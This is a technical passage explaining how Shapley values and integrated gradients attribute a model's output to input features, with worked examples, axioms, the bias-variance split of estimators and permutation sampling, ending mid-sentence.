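# Estimating Shapley and Aumann-Shapley Feature Attributions by Sampling and by Gradient Quadrature

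## What is being estimated, and what can go wrong

A feature attribution divides the output of a machine-learning model, for one particular input, among the features of that input. A feature is any unit that receives credit, such as a column in a table of loan applicants, a pixel, a word fragment, or a group of these. Suppose a credit model outputs 0.8 for an applicant and 0.3 for a reference applicant. An attribution splits the difference of 0.5 into shares for income, age and so on, some of which can be negative. People use these numbers to debug models and to justify individual decisions. Often they use only the ranking of the features.

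Two of the main attribution rules come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a joint venture among its members, and in 1974 he and Robert Aumann extended it to ventures with a continuum of members, each too small to matter alone. In feature attribution, the members, or players, are the features, and the payoff is the model's output. Each rule defines an exact value for every feature, but calculating it usually takes too much computation, so software reports estimates, which can be wrong in several ways.

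### The Shapley value of a feature

For a linear model, the change in output is easy to divide among the features. If the output is $\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$, then moving feature $i$ from a reference value $x'_i$ to its actual value $x_i$ changes the output by $\beta_i(x_i - x'_i)$, whatever values the other features have. When features interact, the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others, so dividing the change requires choosing which values of the other features to consider and how to weight them.

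Before counting contexts, one needs to know what the model outputs when some features are absent, and most models cannot accept an input with holes in it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a simple remedy. They take a second input $x'$, the baseline, whose values stand in for the absent features. An all-black image can serve as a baseline for a vision model, and an average applicant for a credit model. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ features, $S$ for any subset of them and $F$ for the model. The value function is then

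$$v(S) = F(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}),$$

the model's output on a hybrid input that takes its values from $x$ for the features in $S$ and from the baseline for the rest. With every feature present this is $F(x)$, and with none it is $F(x')$.

The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a subset $S$ that lacks it is the difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these differences:

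$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The factorials come from counting orders. Of the $n!$ orders of the features, exactly $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ have the members of $S$ before $i$ and all other features after it. Suppose we start at the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time in random order. The formula gives the average change in the output when feature $i$ switches, taken over all orders.

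### Integrated gradients

The Aumann-Shapley rule fades all features in together. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, brought it to neural networks under the name integrated gradients. The path runs in a straight line from the baseline to the input, with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 marking the position along it, and the attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

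At each point on the path, the partial derivative measures how fast the output changes with feature $i$ alone. The factor in front converts this rate into a change per unit of $\alpha$, and the integral adds up the changes.

Using only the gradient at the input takes less computation than integrating along the path, but it can give badly wrong attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the one-feature function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at the input is zero and the feature gets no credit, even though it caused the entire change. The integral includes the slope on the first half of the path, so it gives the feature the full 1. The integral method needs a model with a usable gradient, which rules out tree ensembles.

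### The axioms, and what they leave open

Both rules satisfy four properties that matter for estimation. Efficiency, which the literature on integrated gradients calls completeness, requires the attributions to add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Symmetry requires equal attributions for two features that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Dummy requires zero attribution for any feature that never affects the output. Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions.

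For a value function on subsets, these four axioms determine the attributions uniquely. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sketch Shapley's argument. It starts with an elementary value function that equals 1 when every feature in some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives features outside $T$ zero attribution, and symmetry and efficiency together give each member of $T$ an attribution of $1/|T|$. Any value function that is zero on the empty set is a weighted sum of these elementary functions, so linearity determines its attributions.

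For a model with continuous inputs, though, the value function records the output only when each feature is at its baseline or actual value, not at the values in between. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many attribution methods satisfy the four axioms in this setting, so singling one out takes a further axiom. For the Shapley value with a baseline, they use demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature cannot lower its attribution. For integrated gradients, they use proportionality, which requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the feature values.

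*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims in the 2017 paper on integrated gradients, and it gives four new characterizations, one of which again relies on proportionality. None of this is a reason to avoid the method, but it means that satisfying the Shapley axioms is not enough to decide between the two rules.

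### A worked example with two features

A small function shows how much can hang on that choice:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2 + 0.2\,x_2,$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. There are four subsets, so the value function has four entries.

| Features present | Hybrid input | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| feature 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| feature 2 | (0, 1) | 0.2 |
| both | (1, 1) | 1.2 |

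There are two orders. If feature 1 switches on ahead of feature 2, it adds nothing, and feature 2 then adds 1.2. If feature 2 leads, it adds 0.2 and feature 1 adds 1.0. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0 + 1.0) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.2 + 0.2) = 0.7 .$$

The elementary value functions give the same answer faster. The table is 0.2 times the function "feature 2 is present" plus 1 times the function "both are present", so feature 2 gets all of the 0.2 and the two features split the 1 equally.

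For integrated gradients, both coordinates equal $\alpha$ along the straight path. The partial derivatives are $2x_1x_2$, which becomes $2\alpha^2$, and $x_1^2 + 0.2$, which becomes $\alpha^2 + 0.2$. Hence

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac23 \approx 0.667, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 (\alpha^2 + 0.2)\,d\alpha = \tfrac13 + 0.2 \approx 0.533 .$$

Both pairs sum to 1.2, as efficiency requires, but the Shapley value ranks feature 2 first, while integrated gradients ranks feature 1 first. All four values are exact, with no estimation error. The rankings differ because the square on $x_1$ changes the output between the four corners but not at the corners.

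Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ and still rank the features in the same order. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(5,1)$, Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley values of 170 and 46 and integrated gradients of 180 and 36, so $x_1$ ranks first under both. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) gives some evidence on how often real rankings flip. It cuts each feature's move from baseline to target value into small steps and treats every step as a separate player, which pushes the Shapley value towards the Aumann-Shapley limit as the steps shrink. On German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants, this changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases compared with the ordinary Shapley split. With a finite number of steps, the result lies somewhere between the two rules, so the figure does not directly measure how often they disagree, and it comes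 from a single dataset. Still, it suggests that reversals like the one above occur outside textbook functions.

### Choosing the target

An estimator's target is the exact quantity it is meant to approximate. The target depends on both the attribution rule, here the Shapley value or integrated gradients, and the baseline. If the baseline in the worked example is changed to $(1,0)$, feature 1 has the same value in the baseline and the input, so both rules give it zero and give feature 2 the whole 1.2. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show that with an all-zeros baseline, the result can depend on how a feature is coded. In their linear model, coding "male" as 0 gives the gender feature an attribution of zero for a male individual, while coding it as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model gives an attribution of −10 for the same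 person.

The rule for removing features matters as much. Instead of using one baseline, an analyst can average the model's output over many reference inputs (the interventional or marginal rule), or only over inputs that are plausible given the features still present (the conditional rule). *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two features record the same quantity in different units, so that $x_1 = 2x_2$ always, and both average zero. The models $10x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 19x_2$ then produce identical outputs on any data that can occur. At the input $(2,1)$, the interventional rule, which treats the features as independent, gives attributions of 20 and 1 for the first model and 2 and 19 for the second. The conditional rule gives each feature 10.5 under either model.

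Zhao and colleagues think the conditional answer is the right one for learning about the data, and they call the distance from it "structural bias". Someone who wants to know which inputs the code uses would want the other answer. They would disagree about which quantity to estimate, so more computing could not settle the matter. From here on, the baseline is fixed and absent features take their baseline values, so each rule has exactly one target.

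### Bias and variance

With the target fixed, two kinds of error remain. Many estimators draw subsets or orders at random, so each run gives a somewhat different result $\hat\phi_i$. Bias is the difference between the average result and the target, $\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_i] - \phi_i$. Variance is the average squared distance of a single result from that average. The mean squared error, the usual summary of accuracy, is the expected squared distance from the target, added up over the features, and it splits exactly into these two parts:

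$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i (\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2\Bigr] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) + \sum_i \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi_i] - \phi_i\bigr)^2 .$$

The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average themselves average to zero.

We can estimate the Shapley values in the worked example from just one order, chosen by a coin toss. Half the time the result is $(0, 1.2)$ and half the time it is $(1.0, 0.2)$. The average equals the true values, $(0.5, 0.7)$, so the estimate is unbiased, but each attribution is off by 0.5 on every toss. The mean squared error, summed over the two features, is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, all of it variance. Both results also add up to 1.2, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual attributions are accurate.

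Integrated gradients can be estimated with a single gradient evaluation, at the midpoint of the path. This gives $(0.5, 0.45)$ on every run, so the variance is zero and all of the error is bias. The bias is −0.167 for feature 1 and −0.083 for feature 2, for a mean squared error of about 0.035. The estimate of 0.5 for feature 1 is exactly that feature's Shapley value, so it would have no error if the Shapley value were the target.

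Variance and bias call for different remedies. Variance shows up when the calculation is repeated, and averaging over more draws reduces it. Averaging repeated runs of a biased calculation leaves the bias in place, even as the result looks more certain. Reducing bias requires changing the procedure, for instance by evaluating the gradient at more points, and detecting it usually requires a trustworthy reference value. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured both for a prediction on census data by running their estimators 250 times and comparing the results with Shapley values from a much longer run.

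Estimators can have bias, variance, or neither. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, averaging over random orders is unbiased but has some variance. One version of TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree models, has bias but no variance, because it estimates conditional averages from the tree's structure. Another version, which uses the baseline or marginal rule, has neither.

Observing that two attributions disagree is not enough to identify the cause. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median Spearman rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical orderings score 1, unrelated ones about 0). Different targets, bias or too few samples could each produce a correlation that low, and anyone who wants to reduce the disagreement has to know which is responsible.

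### Why anyone estimates at all

The Shapley formula for feature $i$ gives every subset's value a nonzero weight, positive if the subset contains $i$ and negative if it does not. If we know nothing about the model's structure, an unevaluated subset could have any value and so change the answer by any amount. An exact calculation therefore needs all $2^n$ values. The same values can be used for every feature, but at a thousand evaluations per second, computing them takes about 17 minutes for 20 features, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features.

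The figure of $2^n$ is an upper bound, and algorithms that use a model's known structure can do much better. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that exact values with a fixed baseline can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles of regression trees. For ensembles of trees that classify by vote, and for several kinds of neural network, it proves that the task is intractable in the worst case, even with a single fixed baseline. These problems are NP-hard or similar, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture is false. Better exact algorithms are therefore unlikely to remove the need for estimation for neural networks in general.

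We compare the effort that estimators require by counting model evaluations and gradient evaluations. A model evaluation is one run of the model on one input. With a fixed baseline, computing one entry $v(S)$ takes one model evaluation, so going through the features of a 100 × 100 image in a single order, with each pixel as a feature, takes about 10,000. Averaging over a hundred reference inputs would multiply these counts by a hundred. A gradient evaluation computes all $n$ partial derivatives at one point, which for a neural network takes a forward pass followed by a backward pass. It requires more compute than a model evaluation, by a factor that depends on the model and the hardware, but it returns a number for every feature at once.

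## When Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values agree

The Shapley formula averages over orders of features, while integrated gradients adds up slopes along a line, so it is hard to tell from the formulas when the two agree. The Shapley value can also be written as an integral along a line, and the two formulas then differ only in which function's derivative they integrate.

### The Shapley value as an integral

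A value function has one entry for each subset of features and nothing in between. Picture the subsets as the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, with coordinate 1 for each present feature and 0 for each absent one. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended the value function from the corners to the whole cube. His multilinear extension is the only function that equals $v$ at every corner and is linear in each coordinate while the others stay fixed:

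$$f(q_1,\dots,q_n)=\sum_{S\subseteq N} v(S)\prod_{i\in S} q_i\prod_{j\notin S}(1-q_j).$$

The two products together give the probability of drawing exactly the subset $S$ when each feature $i$ enters independently with probability $q_i$. So $f$ gives the expected value of a random subset.

Because $f$ is linear in $q_i$, its derivative in that direction is just the value at $q_i=1$ minus the value at $q_i=0$. That difference is the expected marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a random subset $E$ of the other features:

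$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial q_i}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(E\cup\{i\})-v(E)\bigr].$$

Now set every inclusion probability to the same number $q$, which puts us on the main diagonal of the cube. A particular subset $S$ of the other features then has probability $q^{|S|}(1-q)^{n-1-|S|}$. Integrating over $q$ gives

$$\int_0^1 q^{|S|}(1-q)^{n-|S|-1}\,dq=\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!},$$

which is exactly the weight in Shapley's formula. Hence

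$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial q_i}(q,\dots,q)\,dq .$$

This can also be seen without calculus by giving every feature an independent arrival time, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, and if feature $i$ arrives at time $q$, each other feature has already arrived with probability $q$. Averaging the expected marginal contribution of $i$ over its arrival time gives the integral.

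The formula looks like integrated gradients, but it uses the derivative of $f$, which generally differs from that of the model $F$. For the running example, $F = x_1^2x_2+0.2x_2$, the multilinear extension is $f=q_1q_2+0.2q_2$. The square disappears because $f$ depends only on the values of $F$ at the corners, where $x_1$ is 0 or 1 and $x_1^2=x_1$. On the diagonal, the derivatives of $f$ are $q$ and $q+0.2$, which integrate to the Shapley values 0.5 and 0.7, while the derivatives of $F$ are $2\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2+0.2$.

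The two functions differ at the centre of the cube because $f$ averages the model's outputs on the four hybrid inputs, giving $f(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)=0.35$, whereas $F$ is the model's output on a single input with both features at half strength, giving $F(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)=0.225$. Backpropagation through a neural network returns the gradient of $F$, so averaging those gradients along the path does not in general give Shapley values, however many points one uses.

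### Models on which the two rules agree

Suppose the model is multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each feature while the others stay fixed. Moving feature $i$ a fraction $q_i$ of the way from its baseline value to its actual value then changes the output linearly in $q_i$. The resulting function of $(q_1,\dots,q_n)$ is linear in every coordinate and equals $v$ at every corner, so it must be the multilinear extension, the only function with both properties. The Shapley and Aumann-Shapley integrands therefore match at every point of the diagonal, and so do the attributions. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same result by expanding the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$ along the straight path and recovering Shapley's factorial weights term by term.

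Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values agree for any regression with linear terms and products of distinct features, such as $x_1x_2$ or $x_1x_2x_3$. They still agree if the regression also includes any differentiable terms that each depend on a single feature. For a term $g(x_i)$, switching feature $i$ from its baseline to its input value changes the output by $g(x_i)-g(x'_i)$, regardless of the order in which features are switched. Integrating the derivative of $g$ from baseline to input gives the same amount. Both values are linear in the function being explained, so adding such terms to a multilinear function preserves the agreement.

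Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values agree when each term of the model either depends on a single feature, even nonlinearly, or is an interaction that is linear in each feature. They can differ only if a feature interacts with others and has a nonlinear effect within that interaction, as $x_1$ does in $x_1^2x_2$. Even then, the attributions can coincide by symmetry. With baseline zero, both rules split $x_1^2x_2^2$ equally between the two features.

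Neural networks rarely meet the condition exactly. Many use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is only piecewise linear. Feng and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating 10,000 data points from a known function, fitting ReLU networks and computing both attributions at 100 random inputs. For a sum of five single-feature terms, the two rules agree exactly on the true function, and they differed only slightly on the fitted network. The second test used an eight-feature function that included $x_1x_2$, $0.5x_3x_4^2$ and $2\max(x_5,x_6)$. Here the rules already disagree on the true function for some features, and fitting a network did not make the differences much larger. These results suggest that fitting a network typically adds little disagreement, but Feng and colleagues do not report how often the feature ranking changed,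 and even a small difference can swap two features with similar attributions.

### What exponents do to the shares

For a product of powers, the disagreement has a simple form. Take

$$F(x)=x_1^{a_1}x_2^{a_2}\cdots x_n^{a_n}$$

with positive exponents, baseline 0 and every feature equal to 1 at the input. Write $A=a_1+\dots+a_n$. At position $\alpha$ on the path, the partial derivative for feature $i$ is $a_i\alpha^{A-1}$, so

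$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\int_0^1 a_i\alpha^{A-1}\,d\alpha=\frac{a_i}{A}.$$

The Shapley value is $1/n$ for every feature, because the output stays at zero until the last feature is added, and each feature is equally likely to be last. If we write $x_1^2x_2$ as $x_1\cdot x_1\cdot x_2$, integrated gradients divides the credit equally among the three factors, while the Shapley value divides it equally between the two features.

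In the running example, integrated gradients gives 2/3 of the term $x_1^2x_2$ to feature 1 and 1/3 to feature 2, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Both rules give all of $0.2x_2$ to feature 2. This puts feature 2 first under the Shapley value. Under integrated gradients, feature 1 stays first because it gets 1/3 more than feature 2 from the first term, which exceeds 0.2. The rankings would be opposite for any coefficient of $x_2$ between 0 and 1/3, and above 1/3 both rules would put feature 2 first.

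The same shares apply at inputs other than 1, as fractions of the term's value, so with a zero baseline we can handle any polynomial one term at a time. This explains the earlier figures for $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, where the four terms of the expansion are worth 125, 75, 15 and 1. Both methods give the 125 to $x_1$ and the 1 to $x_2$. The Shapley value splits the mixed terms equally, which gives $x_1$ a total of $125+37.5+7.5=170$, while the Aumann-Shapley value splits them in proportion to the exponents, which gives it $125+50+5=180$.

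A baseline closer to the input shrinks the gap. Feng and colleagues give closed forms for a squared interaction with an arbitrary baseline. Subtracting one from the other shows that, for $x_1^2x_2$,

$$\phi_2-\mathrm{IG}_2=\frac{(x_2-x'_2)(x_1-x'_1)^2}{6}.$$

Halving the distance between baseline and input in both features cuts this gap between the Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values to an eighth, but usually shrinks the attributions much less. The two methods can therefore nearly agree for one baseline and rank the features differently for another.

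### The Aumann-Shapley value as a limit

The Aumann-Shapley value is also what the ordinary Shapley value becomes when each feature arrives in many small pieces. Cut both features of $x_1^2x_2$ into $r$ equal units and treat every unit as a player. With $k$ units of feature 1 and $m$ units of feature 2 present, the output is $(k/r)^2(m/r)$. A unit of feature 2 that arrives after $k$ units of feature 1 therefore adds $\tfrac1r(k/r)^2$. In a random order, $k$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $r$. Averaging, and adding up over the $r$ units of feature 2, gives the total

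$$\frac{1}{r+1}\sum_{k=0}^{r}\frac{k^2}{r^2}=\frac{2r+1}{6r}.$$

This is 1/2 at $r=1$, which gives the ordinary Shapley value, and it falls towards the integrated gradients value of 1/3 as $r$ grows. Adding the 0.2 for the running example's other term shows where the ranking reverses.

| Units per feature | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley value) | 0.500 | 0.700 | feature 2 |
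| 2 | 0.583 | 0.617 | feature 2 |
| 3 | 0.611 | 0.589 | feature 1 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.550 | feature 1 |
| limit (integrated gradients) | 0.667 | 0.533 | feature 1 |

Three units per feature are enough to reverse the ranking, so anyone who stops at a finite number of steps, as Belahcen and Mussard do, has to report that number with it.

The limit follows from the law of large numbers. By time $q$ in a random arrival process, about a fraction $q$ of each feature's units have arrived, and the more units there are, the closer the actual fraction stays to $q$. Sundararajan and Najmi describe this process as random walks on a grid inside the cube, which stay closer to the diagonal as the grid becomes finer.

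The same picture also gives the size of the gap. If each of the $r$ units of feature 1 is present with probability $q$, the expected square of the fraction present is $q^2+q(1-q)/r$. The first term integrates to 1/3, the value under integrated gradients. The second term is the variance of the fraction, and it integrates to $1/(6r)$, the excess over 1/3. The variance is largest with whole features, where $r=1$.

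Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, states the general result for continuously differentiable functions. If all players are sufficiently small, each player's Shapley value comes arbitrarily close, relative to the player's size, to an integral of the function's slope along the diagonal. The players need not be equal in size. Neyman describes the limiting value as a player's expected marginal contribution to a "perfect sample", a group that contains the same fraction of every kind of player, with the fraction drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

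### Choosing the target separately from the method

Shapley values don't require sampling and Aumann-Shapley values don't require gradients, though people often pair them this way. One can estimate Aumann-Shapley values without gradients by dividing each feature into ten units, adding the units in random order, running the model after each addition and totaling the changes in output by feature. The average over many orders approximates the ten-unit Shapley value. For feature 2 in $x_1^2x_2$, that value is 0.35, which is 1/60 above the Aumann-Shapley value. Using more units would reduce this bias.

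Conversely, one can estimate Shapley values by quadrature, evaluating the integrand of Owen's formula at a few values of $q$. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (Okhrati and Lipani, 2020) does this, using random subsets to estimate the expected marginal contributions. In the running example, the single point $q=\tfrac12$ is enough. Feature 1 is then present half the time. Feature 2 contributes 1.2 when feature 1 is present and 0.2 when it is absent, so its expected contribution is exactly 0.7.

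Analysts often let their choice of method determine which kind of value they estimate. Fiddler's *Integrated Gradients vs SHAP*, a software vendor's guide co-written by an author of the original integrated-gradients paper, recommends integrated gradients whenever the model has usable gradients and a Shapley-based method otherwise. This advice is sensible for saving computing time. But if an analyst follows it to compare a neural network with a tree ensemble, and both have closely learned the running example's function, the two explanations would rank the features in opposite orders even though the models behave alike. Feng and colleagues recommend the Shapley value with a baseline because it also works for trees, which at least means estimating the same kind of value for every model.

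Some researchers go further and treat integrated gradients as an approximation to the Shapley value that takes less computation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, call its straight path a "shortcut" compared with the Shapley value's paths along the edges of the cube, and argue that the shortcut can make individual attributions inaccurate. The paths do differ, but the difference makes attributions inaccurate only if the Shapley value is the target. If the target is the Aumann-Shapley value, one could just as well call the ordinary Shapley value a crude approximation that uses one unit per feature and is off by 1/6 on $x_1^2x_2$.

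Liu and colleagues propose bringing integrated gradients closer to the Shapley value by running it from many hybrid baselines, each built from a random subset of the features, and averaging the results. They acknowledge that this still departs from the definition of the Shapley value. For $x_1^2x_2$, their procedure gives long-run averages of 7/12 and 5/12, which match neither the Shapley nor the Aumann-Shapley values.

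### The arguments for each target

Shapley's 1953 uniqueness argument is exact, but it concerns players who are either in or out. A defender of integrated gradients can reply that a model with continuous inputs also has much behaviour between those two extremes. For example, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, the functions $x_1x_2$, $x_1^2x_2$ and $x_1^9x_2$ have the same value function and therefore the same Shapley values, even though at $x_1 = 1/2$, $x_2 = 1$ they equal $1/2$, $1/4$ and $1/512$ respectively.

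That reply is unconvincing when the features are binary. The three functions then return identical outputs on every input that can occur, yet integrated gradients gives feature 1 shares of 1/2, 2/3 and 9/10. The differences come entirely from inputs that the model never receives in use.

In 1974, Aumann and Shapley studied games with a continuum of tiny players. As Neyman presents them, their axioms are linearity, symmetry, efficiency and positivity, where positivity means that no player's share is negative if adding players to a group never lowers its payoff. No rule satisfies these axioms on all games with a continuum of players, but exactly one does on several important classes of games. The uniqueness proof relies mainly on symmetry. If the payoff depends only on a group's total size, exchanging any two equally large sets of players leaves it unchanged, so shares must be proportional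 to size. For features, this is a stronger requirement than Shapley's symmetry, because a small step in income and a small step in age must be treated as the same kind of player.

Economists arrived at the same rule when working out how a firm that makes several products in one process should assign a cost per unit to each. In *Allocation of Shared Costs*, Billera and Heath (1982) proved that exactly one procedure has four properties they considered desirable, and credited Aumann and Shapley's work as their inspiration. *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices* credits Mirman and Tauman with a similar axiomatic argument from the same year, and suggests that regulated monopolies could set prices this way. The analogy with features is close when the feature is a quantity, but weaker when it is a diagnosis code, which is either present or absent.

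None of these results shows that one rule dominates the other, which is consistent with a theorem in cost sharing. *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995) considers rules that are additive in the cost function and charge nothing to a participant who never affects the cost. If the units of measurement must not matter, demand monotonicity leads to rules based on orders of arrival, like Shapley's. The cost-sharing counterpart of proportionality, which requires one average price for all interchangeable goods, leads to the Aumann-Shapley rule. No rule in this family can satisfy both demand monotonicity and the average-price requirement. Sundararajan and Najmi extended these results to machine learning by showing that any attribution problem is the difference of two cost-sharing problems. They rescale the features so that the baseline is zero, add a linear function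 steep enough to make the model non-decreasing, and subtract that function's attributions afterwards.

With integrated gradients, increasing a feature can reduce its attribution even when the increase never lowers the output. This happens with $\min(x_1,x_2)$ and a baseline of zero, where the smaller feature gets all the credit because it sets the output along the whole path. As $x_1$ rises from 0.9 to 1.1 with $x_2$ fixed at 1, feature 1's attribution drops from 0.9 to 0. Its Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5, since each feature always gets half of the minimum. Sundararajan and Najmi also use this function, at the input $(5,1)$, but they print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 where their own formula gives 0.5 each. The example therefore doesn't support their suggestion that the Shapley value shows $x_1$ pushing the minimum up and $x_2$ pulling it down.

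The Shapley value has its own drawback. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the balances of two bank accounts and the model is $(x_1+x_2)^3$. Since the model depends only on the sum, a dollar should count the same in either account. At $(5,1)$, integrated gradients gives 36 per dollar in both accounts, while the Shapley value gives 34 per dollar in the first and 46 in the second. Recording one account as two also changes its total Shapley value, but not its total under integrated gradients.

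Friedman proved that every additive rule satisfying the dummy axiom is a weighted average of path methods, which charge each participant for the changes in cost along some route from zero to the full demand. Both rules belong to this family. Integrated gradients uses one diagonal path, and the Shapley value averages over the paths along the edges. *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) also compares how the rules extend from two participants to many. Consistency, roughly the requirement that shares stay the same when some participants pay theirs and leave, is enough to determine the Aumann-Shapley rule for any number of participants from its two-person version. The Shapley rule needs two further requirements, that shares not depend on participants' names or on the units of measurement. This makes the Aumann-Shapley rule tidier, but the argument takes the two-person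 division as given, and the rules already give different answers for $x_1^2x_2$, which has only two features.

Integrated gradients fades an image in from black, producing dimmer versions of the same image, while the Shapley value requires images in which some pixels are black and others have their full brightness. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the mixed images less realistic, which favours integrated gradients for pictures. This advantage does not carry over to text. The approach in Fiddler's guide is to integrate over word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent words, and a point halfway between two embeddings usually represents no word.

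Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attribution methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. This is right mathematically, but the features often supply a reason to prefer one set of axioms. For a blood-pressure reading, intermediate values occur in real patients, so an explanation should partly reflect the model's response to them. The Shapley value is more suitable for a yes-or-no answer on a form, where only the two endpoints occur.

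## Sampling marginal contributions

A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders of the features, so averaging over a random sample of orders gives an estimate. Irwin Mann and Shapley used this method in 1960 to analyse the US electoral college.

### One order at a time

Permutation sampling starts with a random order of the features, with all orders equally likely. Run the model on the baseline. Switch the first feature in the order to its actual value, run the model again and credit the change in output to that feature. Leave it switched on, do the same with the second feature, and continue until every feature has its actual value. Then draw a new order and start again from the baseline. After $M$ orders, average the changes for each feature:

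$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl[v\bigl(P_i^{(m)}\cup\{i\}\bigr)-v\bigl(P_i^{(m)}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $P_i^{(m)}$ is the set of features ahead of feature $i$ in order $m$.

One order takes $n+1$ model evaluations and gives a marginal contribution for all $n$ features. Each output between the first and last is used twice, as the "after" value for one feature and the "before" value for the next. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that this takes about half as many evaluations as computing both values separately for every feature. They explained image classifications by ResNet50, a neural network, with each image divided into 256 tiles. For one image, 100 orders took 25,700 evaluations and about 40 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

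The number of evaluations can be reduced a little further because every order begins at the same baseline and ends at the same input. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, gives an upper bound of $2+M(n-1)$ distinct evaluations. Storing the outputs avoids further evaluations whenever two orders pass through the same subset. This matters for climate models, where one evaluation can be a full simulation. With 14 factors, such as carbon dioxide and methane, 100 orders need at most 1,302 runs, compared with 16,384 for the exact values.

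### Bias and standard error

Permutation sampling is unbiased for any model and any number of orders. All orders are equally likely, so the expected contribution of a feature in one random order is its average over all orders, which is the Shapley value. Averaging several draws leaves the expectation unchanged.

The noise in the estimate depends on $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of feature $i$'s contribution over all orders. With $M$ independent orders, the standard error is $\sigma_i/\sqrt M$, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many orders. In practice $\sigma_i$ is unknown, so we replace it with the standard deviation of the sampled contributions. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors then gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

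In the running example, $F=x_1^2x_2+0.2x_2$, feature 1 contributes 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. The standard deviation of this contribution is 0.5, so averaging over 100 random orders gives a standard error of 0.05, and the estimate usually lands between 0.4 and 0.6. Feature 2 contributes 0.2 if it comes first and 1.2 if it comes second, so it has the same standard error. The noise comes entirely from the interaction between the features. Without it, each feature would contribute the same amount in every order, and one order would give the exact values.

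Jansma also gives a guarantee that covers all features at once. Suppose no feature's contribution varies by more than $r$ between orders. Then every estimate lies within $\varepsilon$ of its target, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$M\ge\frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

For $r=1$ and an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, this requires 220 orders for two features and 530 for a thousand. The number of orders grows slowly with the number of features, but each order needs more evaluations, so a thousand features would take about 530,000 evaluations. The guarantee is conservative. For feature 1 in the running example, 97 orders are enough for the same precision under the normal approximation.

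### Why the estimates always add up

Let $S_k$ be the set of the first $k$ features in some order. The contributions in that order add up to

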